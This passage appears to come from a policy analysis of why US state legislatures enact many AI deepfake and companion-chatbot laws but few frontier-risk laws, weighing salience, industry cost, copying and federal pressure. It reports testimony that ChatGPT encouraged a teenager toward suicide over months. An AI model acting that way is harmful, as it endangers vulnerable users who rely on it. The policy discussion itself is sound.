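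Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. Quinnipiac's March poll is consistent with this. Seventy percent of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people worried that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Jain also compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If he is right, AI could quickly become more important to voters after a crisis, even if their beliefs about the risk don't change.

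### Which harms do people fear most?

There is no stable order. It changes with the list of harms and with what people have to do with the list.

| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Travis M., October 2025 | Rate concern about 16 harms, one at a time | Misinformation first, scams second, job loss fourth, ceding control to AI seventh |
| YouGov, March 2026 | State concern about effects of technology | Misinformation 84%, children's development 79%, end of the human race 41% |
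| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Predict AI's effect on each area over ten years | Negative for children's safety online 61%, jobs 58%, accuracy of news 51% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Choose the greater concern | People using AI to do harm 52%, autonomous AI agents 33% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Rate priorities for the government | About 80% each for protecting workers and keeping AI under human control |

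Misinformation ranks first in two of these surveys, but it ranks below children's safety and jobs in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults. Privacy and data security ranked worst in that survey, with 69% expecting AI to have a negative effect on them. Respondents could not rank loss of control because it was not on the list.

Polls show the least concern about loss of control when they make people choose between it and misuse. When people can give every goal a high priority, as in the AP-NORC poll, preventing loss of control rates as high as protecting jobs. The same pattern appears within Quinnipiac's September poll, where 73% were concerned about survival but only 33% were more worried about autonomous agents than about humans with harmful intentions. Misuse can also be catastrophic, as when a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon.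 The 52% who worried more about misuse therefore include an unknown amount of concern about catastrophic risk, and the figure doesn't show that people want deepfakes dealt with first.

The description of a harm also affects how people rate it. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. showed each of 403 American participants a short explanation before asking for a rating. The explanation of ceding control to AI discussed advertising and video recommendations, which are very different from a model escaping its developer. Many of the confidence intervals also overlapped, so the difference between fourth and seventh place may be due to sampling chance. Only the top three were clearly separate from most of the list.

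In a June survey of 3,488 adults, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). This fear is at least as common as most of the fears about children or misinformation. State legislators still write far fewer bills about AI and employment than about deepfakes, so widespread worry is evidently not enough to produce laws.

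### What changed during 2026

Polls can show a trend only if they repeat the same question, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable opinion data on AI is rare. Two pollsters asked the same questions twice in 2026.

| Question | First poll | Second poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March | 53%, September |
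| Opposes an AI data center in own community (Quinnipiac) | 65%, March | 72%, September |
| AI's effect on the U.S. over ten years will be negative (Annenberg) | 42%, February–March | 40%, June–July |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65%, February–March | 68%, June–July |
| Opposes new data centers in own area (Annenberg) | 49%, February–March | 61%, June–July |

Only opposition to data centers rose by more than sampling error can explain. The Annenberg result is especially solid because 1,241 people took part in both rounds, and opposition among them rose by 12.5 points. General opinion of AI had worsened earlier. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Pew's yearly question shows less change, with 52% more concerned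 than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier and 52% in 2023.

None of the questions repeated in 2026 is about catastrophe, so these polls don't measure how much the autumn's events changed people's minds about it. YouGov's 41% in March and Quinnipiac's 73% in September are answers to different questions, so the 32-point gap is not evidence that concern rose. Nor is Quinnipiac's 80% in March evidence that it fell, because that question was about general concern about AI.

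The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). This new gap could make laws on catastrophic risk harder to pass in Republican states.

### Belief or priority?

Many voters believe AI poses a catastrophic risk. A quarter think extinction is likely, and far more see some risk. If the availability heuristic alone shaped these beliefs, fewer voters would worry about a disaster nobody has experienced, although the survey question surely raises the numbers by mentioning the risk.

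Voters do neglect catastrophic AI risk, at least in the sense that believing in it hardly affects how they rank issues. It is harder to say whether this is a mistake, given the choice of candidates and the other problems voters face. But voters rank AI as a whole low, and none of these polls asked whether deepfakes or chatbots would decide anyone's vote. The polls therefore give no evidence that voters put visible AI harms ahead of catastrophic ones when they choose a candidate. This is a difficulty for the simplest version of the salience explanation, in which legislators pass deepfake laws because voters will otherwise punish them at the next election.

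## How does pressure from constituents reach legislators?

A legislator can act on deepfakes even if hardly anyone will vote on the issue, because the people who contact her office are a small and unusual part of the electorate. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) summarizes a New York University study of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021. The topics state legislators tweeted about followed those of their constituents, especially partisans who pay close attention to state politics, as well as those of members of Congress and, less strongly, state media. Presidents and national outlets such as CNN had no substantial effect. The study measured attention, not lawmaking, so it doesn't show that engaged constituents get the laws they want, but it helps explain how an issue near the bottom of a national poll can get a legislator's attention.

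### From a Texas high school to the Rose Garden

In October 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, learned that a fellow student had used AI to make fake nude images of her and was sharing them on Snapchat. Within a day, images of nine girls were circulating at her school, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025). The school identified the boy within a week but did not give the families his name because he was a minor. He received an in-school suspension, according to FOX 4's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes new legislation*.

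That December, Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, began contacting state representatives and U.S. Senator Ted Cruz. State senator Phil King contacted the family and worked with them on a state bill. Cruz's office replied in April 2024. Snapchat had not answered McAdams's messages. After the family met Cruz, he told his staff to contact the company, and the images came down within an hour.

Cruz proposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Berry spoke at the news conference introducing it and at a Senate hearing in Dallas, which FOX 4 covered. National coverage followed, including CBS News' *Teen victim of AI-generated "deepfake pornography" urges Congress*. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in February 2025, and the House passed it in April with only two votes against. Berry and her mother were in the White House Rose Garden when President Trump signed it on May 19, about nineteen months after the incident.

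Local news seems to have mattered less at the start of this process than one might expect. McAdams approached the politicians herself, and much of the coverage came from events they arranged to promote the bill.

Cruz called Berry "the impetus for this bill", but sponsors have an obvious reason to describe a bill's origins that way. He also credited three other advocates in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap endorsed the bill, so its easy passage doesn't show that a victim's testimony can overcome strong opposition.

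### Two families and two chatbot laws

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in Florida in 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a companion chatbot. She sued the company that made it, and the next year she campaigned for SB 243 in California. She held a press conference with the bill's author, State Senator Steve Padilla, and testified at several hearings, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. Her son had died in another state, so pressure on legislators can come from outside their own districts.

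In August 2025 Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about a second death, that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California. The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 to 1 on September 10, and the Senate passed it by 33 to 3 the next day. Less than a week later, Adam's father told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT had encouraged his son toward suicide for months (Raine, 2025, *Written Testimony*). Garcia and another mother also testified at the hearing, which Lima-Strong (2025, *Transcript*) describes as the first major one by U.S. lawmakers on chatbot safety.

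California named its next chatbot law, SB 1119, after Adam Raine. It passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children*, published by Senator Steve Padilla's office. At the signing on September 10, 2026, Governor Newsom said that parents "can't compete" with social media companies' engineering, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote the legislation, spoke of raising teenagers herself (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Legislators with teenage children can recognize other parents' worries from their own experience, with little need for polling.

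The families' testimony probably did more to get a bill passed than to shape its contents. When the California State Assembly's privacy committee analyzed SB 243, the bill required regular third-party audits, and technology trade groups opposed it. The final law does not require audits. Newsom also vetoed the stricter AB 1064 in October 2025, when both deaths were already well known. SB 1119 built on the vetoed bill a year later, after months of negotiation and with OpenAI's support.

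These cases are also a biased sample, because both ended in laws. Most of the 34 deepfake bills before the Texas legislature in 2025 had no chance of passing, and families presumably campaigned for some of those too.

### Why legislators want a bill they can take credit for

Cruz's call to Snapchat is a good example of what the political scientist David Mayhew called *credit claiming* in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). Mayhew assumed that members of Congress mainly want to be re-elected, and reasoned that they would, among other things, try to make voters believe they had personally caused the government, or one of its agencies, to do something good. This is easiest when the benefit goes to a particular person, group or place and the member plainly helped bring it about, as with Berry's family, who could say exactly what Cruz had done for them.

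Legislators can claim much less credit for a law against catastrophic risk. If the law works, no disaster occurs, and nobody can tell whether one would have occurred without it. No family can stand beside the governor and say that the law came too late for their child but will protect others.

Mayhew also described *position taking*, in which a politician gains support by making a statement that voters like, even if it leads to no action. A legislator could therefore benefit from introducing a bill on catastrophic risk even if it failed. Yet state legislators introduced only about seven bills on frontier AI in 2025, so it seems that few expected the position to win them much support.

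Brennen and colleagues expected two kinds of behavior from legislators in the 2026 election year. Legislators might look for "easy legislative wins", or they might introduce bills mainly to talk about them in speeches, in which case many child-safety bills would fail. By July there were more than 100 chatbot bills and 14 chatbot laws, which fits both predictions.

### Do voters reward prevention?

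The best-known evidence that voters reward relief more than prevention comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in U.S. counties between 1988 and 2004. Doubling relief payments before an election raised that party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average. Spending on preparedness, such as measures that reduce flood damage, did not raise the party's share.

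They also estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, so a president who spent $10 million on preparedness would save the country about $150 million but gain no votes. The federal government spent only 3% of its disaster money on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021). The return would probably fall if the government spent much more, since the best projects would already be done.

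Voters might fail to reward preparedness because they don't want it or because they don't know about it. A later study in *Political Behavior*, as described by Route Fifty, suggests the second explanation. People who opposed spending on preparedness tended to lack information or have misconceptions about its advantages over relief. A lack of personal experience with disasters did not explain their opposition.

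This fits poorly with the availability heuristic, which predicts that people who have lived through a flood will be keener to prepare for the next one. If information matters more than experience, advocates of laws on catastrophic AI risk may be able to win support by explaining what a law would prevent, without waiting for a disaster. But people who tell a researcher they support preparedness may not vote for a politician because of it.

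The comparison with AI is loose because Healy and Malhotra studied presidents and public money, whereas the AI laws mostly regulate companies and cost states little. SB 1119 also passed almost unanimously even though it is a preventive law, with risk assessments and limits that apply before a child is harmed. Legislators can apparently take credit for prevention when the same measures might have saved a victim the public already knows about. The relevant difference may therefore be between preventing a repeat and preventing a first occurrence, rather than between relief and prevention.

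### What officials think about AI

Hatz and colleagues surveyed about 500 county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after the public began using ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. These results don't suggest that officials were indifferent to AI until a victim appeared. The officials mostly expected familiar harms between 2025 and 2050, with 83% predicting more surveillance and 69% more misinformation. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

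State legislators held similar views even earlier. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* reports a survey of 129 legislative offices in 44 states from late 2021 and early 2022. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-three percent considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

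In an even smaller, more recent poll, 40 members of Ohio's 132-seat legislature answered questions about AI in March 2026. Most used AI in their work, but they were undecided about how to regulate it and who should do so, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Undecided legislators may welcome a bill that addresses harm to a clear victim with a remedy other states have already tried.

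Many states have set up committees to study AI and recommend policy. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) checked 18 of these committees' reports for 24 kinds of risk. Half of the reports mentioned disinformation, surveillance or influence at scale. Only about three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human interests. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, so they can't show what legislators think after the events of 2026. But they are consistent with the small number of frontier bills in 2025. A legislator who relied on her state's committee would often not have come across catastrophic risk.

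Schiff and Schiff (2024) tested whether stories move legislators more than facts do. In late 2021, they worked with a think tank to email nearly every state legislator in the country, about 7,300 people. Some emails told a story about AI, such as one about a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information about AI, and a control group received only basic facts about the think tank. Stories made legislators 30% more likely than the control email did to click a link or sign up for a webinar, but expert information worked just as well.

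The stories should have done better if vividness were as powerful as the salience explanation assumes. One of them was about competition between the United States and China, which has no individual victim, and legislators were as interested in economic and geopolitical themes as in social ones. Clicking a link takes much less commitment than sponsoring a bill, and an email is much less moving than a bereaved parent at a hearing. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think legislators will listen to evidence about a risk with no victims yet.

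### Support in both parties

Chatbot laws spread to Republican states much faster than frontier laws did. Brennen sorts states by *trifecta*, meaning one party holds the governorship and both houses of the legislature. The figures for frontier laws also include Illinois.

| Laws | Democratic trifectas | Republican trifectas |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots, 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| Companion chatbots and similar, 2026 to July 1 | 6 | 8 |
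| Frontier models, 2025 and 2026 | 3 | 0 |

In the first half of 2026, 35% of the 23 states with Republican trifectas passed a chatbot law, as did 38% of the 16 with Democratic trifectas. Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strict age verification and parental oversight.

Only 31% of the AI laws that states passed in the first half of 2026 had sponsors from both parties, about the same as the 32% in 2025. The share with primary sponsors from both parties fell from 11% to 7%. The parties have come to agree more on which subjects deserve a law, but they are not cooperating more on the bills.

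Pressure from parents in both parties is a plausible reason for that agreement, but the federal government may also have contributed. In his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, President Trump said that child-safety rules should be exempt. Republican legislators could therefore regulate chatbots without defying him, which would have been harder with a bill on frontier AI.

### Data centers

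The campaign against data centers shows that voters can put heavy pressure on politicians without a sympathetic victim. For about fifteen years, state laws on data centers mostly gave them tax breaks. In 2026, states had passed 28 data-center laws by July, many of which gave states more control over the industry. Oklahoma required electric companies to charge large customers for the costs they cause, and Idaho limited where data centers can buy water for cooling. Dozens of cities paused data-center construction.

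Only 21% of adults would support a new data center in their area, according to an Annenberg survey that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May. Brennen reports that legislators in Maine and New York passed bills to pause data center construction. Maine's governor vetoed its bill, and New York's was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision in July, so even broad opposition doesn't always produce a law.

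Higher electricity bills and heavy water use are less shocking than a child's death, but they affect a voter's own household, and she knows which data center to blame. She can also complain to her city, which can pause construction. Fear of losing a job to AI is just as personal, but a worried employee usually has no local decision to try to block.

These voters may not support laws on catastrophic risk. Someone who objects to her electricity bill might be satisfied if the data center paid for its own power, as Oklahoma's law is meant to ensure, even if the models running there were extremely dangerous.

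### Who would make up a constituency for catastrophic risk?

A constituency concerned about catastrophic risk would need people who contact legislators about it, credible witnesses, and an organization that stays involved after a bill fails. Finding enough people may be the easiest part. In The Argument's 2026 poll, about 2% of registered voters both thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and ranked it among their top two issues. California has about 23 million registered voters and 80 Assembly districts, so if its voters resemble the national sample, each district has nearly 6,000 such voters. A few dozen of them calling in the same week would get their legislator's attention. But they don't know one another, whereas the Aledo families shared a school and opponents of a data center share a neighborhood.

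Advocacy groups currently apply much of the pressure on AI that constituents apply on other issues. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for stricter frontier laws, and the AI Policy Institute commissions polls that show legislators what their voters think. In the institute's *New Polling* (2026), 55% of voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, and an allied group, the AI Policy Network, used the results to call for legislation. A poll is a weak substitute for phone calls, particularly when it asks about AI risks in general and comes from a group that wants a law. Child-safety advocates are better placed because they have a larger audience. In *Written Testimony* (2025), Torney told the Senate that his organization, Common Sense Media, serves more than 150 million parents and educators. Many of them may only read its film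 reviews, but no group concerned with catastrophic risk can reach as many people.

Scientists are the most plausible witnesses. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, legislators of both parties ranked academics second on average among seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social implications. Two Colorado bills suggest that academic testimony can matter. No academics testified on a 2021 bill about insurers' use of AI, which passed on a party-line vote. Six testified in favor of a 2022 bill to limit facial recognition, which won some Republican votes. The debates on the two bills also differed in how much they centered on race, so the testimony may not explain the Republican votes.

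Employees of AI companies could testify about dangers that outsiders can't see, and whistleblower protections in California and Connecticut make this somewhat safer for them. But neither scientists nor employees can threaten many legislators with lost votes. They also have to persuade legislators that the risk is real, which Garcia and the Raines did not have to do.

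## What besides salience could explain the difference?

Catastrophic-risk bills face other obstacles besides the lack of a constituency. They regulate some of the world's richest companies, and sponsors usually can't write them as amendments to existing criminal laws. Since December 2025, sponsors have also faced opposition from the White House. Any of these obstacles could leave a state with several deepfake laws and no frontier law, even if its legislators thought about both dangers equally often.

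### Cost to industry

A law that puts heavy costs on a few companies gives each of them a reason to oppose it, while the people it protects may hardly notice it. Most deepfake laws avoid that opposition because they punish whoever makes or shares the image. Of the 276 state AI laws that Hayden counted for 2023 to 2025, only 33, passed by 12 states, specifically regulate those who develop or deploy AI.

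In 2026 the industry carried its opposition into elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that some of them set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept. The two leading networks were Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, and Public First, which opposes the industry's campaign against regulation. Together they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes The Intercept's figures. About $21.3 million of that was spent supporting or opposing a single congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act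 and who lost his race.

A legislator considering a frontier bill might well take that as a warning. But Bores said the spending raised AI's profile as an issue, and most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed lost in November, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

The campaign money also came too late to explain the laws of 2025. Lobbying does not easily explain why legislators introduce so few frontier bills. They may hold back because they expect companies to defeat such bills, but bill counts cannot show this.

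### Legal fit and jurisdiction

Extending a criminal statute can take only a few words. Hayden reports that 45 states have updated their child-pornography laws to cover images made or altered with AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added a person's voice to the name, photograph and likeness that state law already protected. The sponsor of a frontier bill has to define a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a reportable incident, then find an agency to receive the reports.

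Laws on catastrophic risk do not always need new institutions, though. California sends incident reports under SB 53 to an existing emergency office and leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Legal fit also poorly explains laws on political deepfakes, which restrict the kind of speech that courts protect most strongly. Twenty-three states still passed 30 of these laws between 2023 and 2025, about as many as they passed on sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. Legislators may have needed little persuasion because they are candidates themselves.

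Jurisdiction could also matter because weapons and national security are mainly federal concerns, which a state legislator might reasonably leave to Congress. If this explained the pattern, Congress should have acted on catastrophic risk before deepfakes. Instead, it has passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers deepfakes, but no frontier AI law. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because Congress passes so few bills. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found 558 AI-related bills in the six most recent Congresses, of which 14 became law.

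### Expert disagreement and copying

Legislators may also hesitate to regulate a danger when experts disagree about how likely it is. Le and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, but the mean was 16%, so some respondents must have given much higher numbers. It is hard to tell how much this disagreement affects lawmaking without measuring it each year and comparing it with the laws passed. The chatbot laws are slight evidence against this explanation, because their supporters relied on particular deaths rather than an agreed estimate of how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

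Copying can turn a small early difference into a large one. Once a state has passed a law that its courts haven't struck down, legislators elsewhere can borrow the text. States had been copying deepfake laws for years before California passed the first frontier law in September 2025. States have since begun to copy frontier laws too. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that a Massachusetts bill reproduced California's text, and that legislators in Illinois, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced bills with additions of their own. In four of those five states, the additions included a requirement to publish a plan for protecting children. Adding a visible harm to a frontier bill was not enough to pass it in Nebraska, Tennessee or Utah.

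California and New York passed the first laws on companion chatbots in the same year as the first frontier laws. In the first half of 2026, states passed 14 laws on companion and similar chatbots, most of which Brennen describes as building on those first two chatbot laws. Only Illinois followed with a full frontier law. The age of the laws available to copy therefore can't explain why chatbot laws spread faster.

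### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and, until Congress creates one, directs federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes these steps:

- The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
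- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- Other agencies consider whether to withhold discretionary grants from states that pass or enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

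The order threatens frontier laws more directly than it does most deepfake laws. Frontier laws consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties, and the Commerce Department's list must include any law that may compel developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment.

Under the order, the federal law that the White House drafts should not preempt state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure or the state's own use of AI. These exemptions are narrower than is widely assumed, because they don't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. A Republican legislator could still take them as a sign that a chatbot bill was safe. Brennen thinks they may have reduced the order's chilling effect on child-safety and data-center legislation, but that both subjects would have attracted a lot of attention anyway.

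The evidence that the order deterred states is mixed. Ten fewer states had passed an AI law by July 2026 than a year earlier, although some legislatures had no regular session in 2026. If the threat to broadband money was responsible, states with more of it at stake should have been less likely to pass AI laws. The data fit this only if California is counted as a state without a new law. States without a new AI law had an average of $921 million in broadband funding, compared with $742 million for states with one. Brennen calculated that moving California to the second group would change the averages to $780 million and $874 million, and California has since passed AI laws. Party control made little difference. Sixty-one percent of states with Republican trifectas had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those with Democratic trifectas.

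An order from December 2025 also cannot explain why states had passed so many more deepfake laws than frontier laws by then. Congress had debated a moratorium on state AI laws earlier that year, but Brennen and colleagues believe the threat of one encouraged some Democratic states to regulate AI strongly, citing the RAISE Act as an example. Federal pressure may therefore have produced more frontier legislation in Democratic states and less in Republican ones.

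### What each explanation predicts

Salience predicts that vivid subjects will get more laws. Each rival makes at least one prediction that salience does not.

| Explanation | Prediction that salience does not make | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to industry | Vivid but costly bills fail, and dull but cheap ones pass | Mostly supports it, with exceptions in 2026 |
| Legal fit | Bills that need new kinds of rules stay rare even when the subject is vivid | Chatbot laws count against it |
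| Jurisdiction | Congress acts on catastrophic risk before deepfakes | Counts against it, weakly |
| Expert disagreement | Laws increase as experts converge, even without an incident | No good test |
| Copying | Two kinds of law with equally old models spread equally fast | Counts against it |
| Federal pressure | The gap opens or widens after Washington threatens the states | Cannot explain 2025; may matter in 2026 |

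### A vivid bill that companies opposed

The clearest test of cost against salience is California's choice between two chatbot bills in 2025, SB 243 and Assembly Bill 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act. Both dealt with the same product and reached the same governor at about the same time, after the same deaths, but they differed mainly in what they required. The LEAD Act was broader still when it was introduced. It would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, along with social scoring and some facial recognition, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

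*Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that two trade groups, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, came to support SB 243 as an alternative to the stricter LEAD Act. A third, TechNet, opposed both bills. A coalition led by CCIA (2025) wrote to the governor asking him to veto the LEAD Act, objecting to its vague definitions and "unreasonable knowledge standards". Common Sense Media, which sponsored the LEAD Act, withdrew its support for SB 243 because it thought amendments had made the bill too weak. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed the LEAD Act, which he feared might amount to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots.

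Salience can't explain that choice, because both bills were about equally salient. The cost to industry can explain it, but so can the governor's stated reason. His objection resembled the trade groups' arguments, which could mean that the groups persuaded him or that their arguments had merit. Even the size of their campaign is uncertain. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) calls it a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". *California Becomes Frontline in Battle Over AI Companions* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) puts groups' spending on the lobbying fight in the tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars.

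The victory lasted less than a year. Supporters of the LEAD Act tried to put a stricter measure on the 2026 ballot, encouraged by polls showing strong support for regulation in both parties, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. By September 2026 OpenAI was supporting SB 1119, which restored much of what Newsom had vetoed. The companies may have preferred a law they could negotiate to one that voters would pass as written. If so, salience worked mainly by making it riskier for companies to keep opposing a bill, rather than by outweighing the cost of the bill.

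On the day he signed SB 1119, Newsom also signed a law that requires social media companies to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16, or keep those users off their platforms. Lecher thought it might be the most controversial of the 13 bills signed that day. The law probably threatens the companies' revenue more than SB 243 did. New York's chatbot law, which also passed in 2026, prohibits twelve features and is apparently costly too, and it addresses a similarly vivid harm. Costly bills can evidently become law when enough people care about the harm, though they may take longer.

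### Broad rules on discrimination

*Algorithmic discrimination* occurs when software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment treats people worse because of their race, sex or another protected trait. It is unrelated to catastrophic risk and can already harm identifiable people, yet broad bills against it have done even worse than frontier bills. Legislators introduced dozens of "comprehensive" bills in 2025, and Brennen and colleagues found that all of them failed.

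In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad law, which gave developers and deployers a duty of care and required impact assessments. The state postponed it, a federal lawsuit challenged it with the Justice Department's support, and a court paused its enforcement. In May 2026, before the original took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices and disclosure, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and the next year the state opted only for a study of independent organizations that could assess AI systems.

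Colorado's retreat looks like the weakening of SB 1047 into SB 53. In both cases, a duty to disclose replaced a duty to prevent harm, which suggests that broad duties on companies are hard to enact whatever the harm. A theory based only on catastrophic risk being remote or hard to imagine would not explain this.

This case doesn't isolate the effect of cost, however. Brennen and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programs, and the executive order criticizes Colorado's law by name. Salience might also have been low, since rejected applicants rarely learn that software was the reason. Comparing broad and narrow bills on the same subject is more helpful. While the broad bills were failing, Republican and Democratic states passed at least six laws in the first half of 2026 that restrict health insurers' use of AI. Narrow laws create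 fewer opponents, but a sick person whose insurer refuses to pay is also an unusually sympathetic victim.

### Dull laws that passed

AI laws can pass without being salient. Hayden counts 85 laws between 2023 and 2025 on government use of AI or on AI committees and task forces, slightly more than the 82 on deepfakes. Twenty-two states set up bodies to study AI or advise on it. Few voters could name one of these laws, yet in 2025 a bill on government use was nearly as likely to pass as a deepfake bill.

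These laws cost companies little, and a legislature has clear authority over its own agencies, so both industry cost and legal fit predict their success. The executive order's exemption for state use of AI can't explain that success, because all 85 laws date from 2025 or earlier.

### Scores for salience and cost

Le and colleagues tried to compare salience and cost directly in an appendix to GPS-Bench, a set of tests for how well language models predict the effects of policies. They scored eleven real measures for public salience, from 0 to 1, and for cost to industry. Governments had adopted all three measures that scored high on salience and low on cost, but only one of the five that scored low on salience and high on cost. The average salience score was 0.68 for adopted measures and 0.47 for the rest.

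Sorting the eleven measures by both scores shows the difficulty:

| Salience score | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 3 of 3 adopted | No cases | No cases |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | 0 of 1 adopted | 2 of 2 adopted | 1 of 5 adopted |

Every highly salient measure was also cheap, so the scores can't show whether public concern or the companies' indifference led to its adoption. The rules "adopted unless the cost is high" and "adopted if salience is at least 0.55" each classify nine of the eleven measures correctly.

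Recoding a single case breaks the tie between cost and salience. The only low-cost measure coded as a failure is "voluntary firm commitments", but the same appendix elsewhere describes these as easy to adopt. If they are counted as adopted, cost correctly predicts ten cases and salience at most nine. A state law against AI discrimination, apparently Colorado's, is coded as adopted. If it is counted as a failure because it was repealed, salience correctly predicts nine cases and cost eight.

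The scores are also doubtful. Le and colleagues assigned the cost ratings by hand and took the salience scores from polls that measure how worried people are, not how much attention an issue gets. They give poll figures for deepfakes, scams, job loss and bias, but not for the 0.40 they assign to frontier rules. Using Quinnipiac's later finding that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival would raise that score to 0.73, and the frontier rules would then count as highly salient measures that failed because they were costly. Using YouGov's 41% would leave the score almost unchanged.

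The sample also includes a presidential directive and a European rule, so it isn't a sample of state bills, and the appendix gives no procedure for choosing the eleven. Le and colleagues present this part as a record of an earlier system, not as a result of the paper.

The same system used language models to play voters, politicians and companies. When Le and colleagues moved a failed frontier bill to one week after a catastrophic AI attack, the predicted probability of adoption rose to 82%. For a ban on election deepfakes, it fell to 30% when the public was unaware of the problem and compliance was expensive. The second test changed salience and cost at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. Both results are a language model's predictions about legislatures, and the model may have learned to predict the pattern in question.

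### How much can salience claim?

Salience explains very little about the laws on government use and task forces, which make up 31% of Hayden's total. It also doesn't explain why the LEAD Act failed and SB 243 passed, or why Colorado's duty of care became a duty to disclose. Industry opposition better explains how much a law requires.

Salience is more likely to explain which subjects legislators choose when they regulate companies. The number of chatbot bills rose from about nine in 2025 to more than 100 in the first half of 2026. Neither the states' legal powers nor their technical expertise could have changed that much in a year. But in that time, two families' stories became national news, two states passed laws that others could copy, and the president ordered that the White House's proposal for a federal AI law should not preempt state child-safety laws.

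Frontier bills also had templates to copy, and some companies had stopped opposing them. Engine reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar efforts elsewhere. Even so, there were 14 new chatbot laws and one new frontier law. Salience could therefore explain at most a roughly fourteen-to-one difference in 2026, after allowing for copying and for the ease of amending a criminal statute.

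Federal pressure probably explains part of that ratio, because eight of the chatbot laws came from states under Republican control, where defying the president is hardest. In states under Democratic control, the ratio was only six to one, based on just seven laws. Salience doesn't explain all of the remaining gap, because California's frontier law already covers most of the companies other states would want to regulate.

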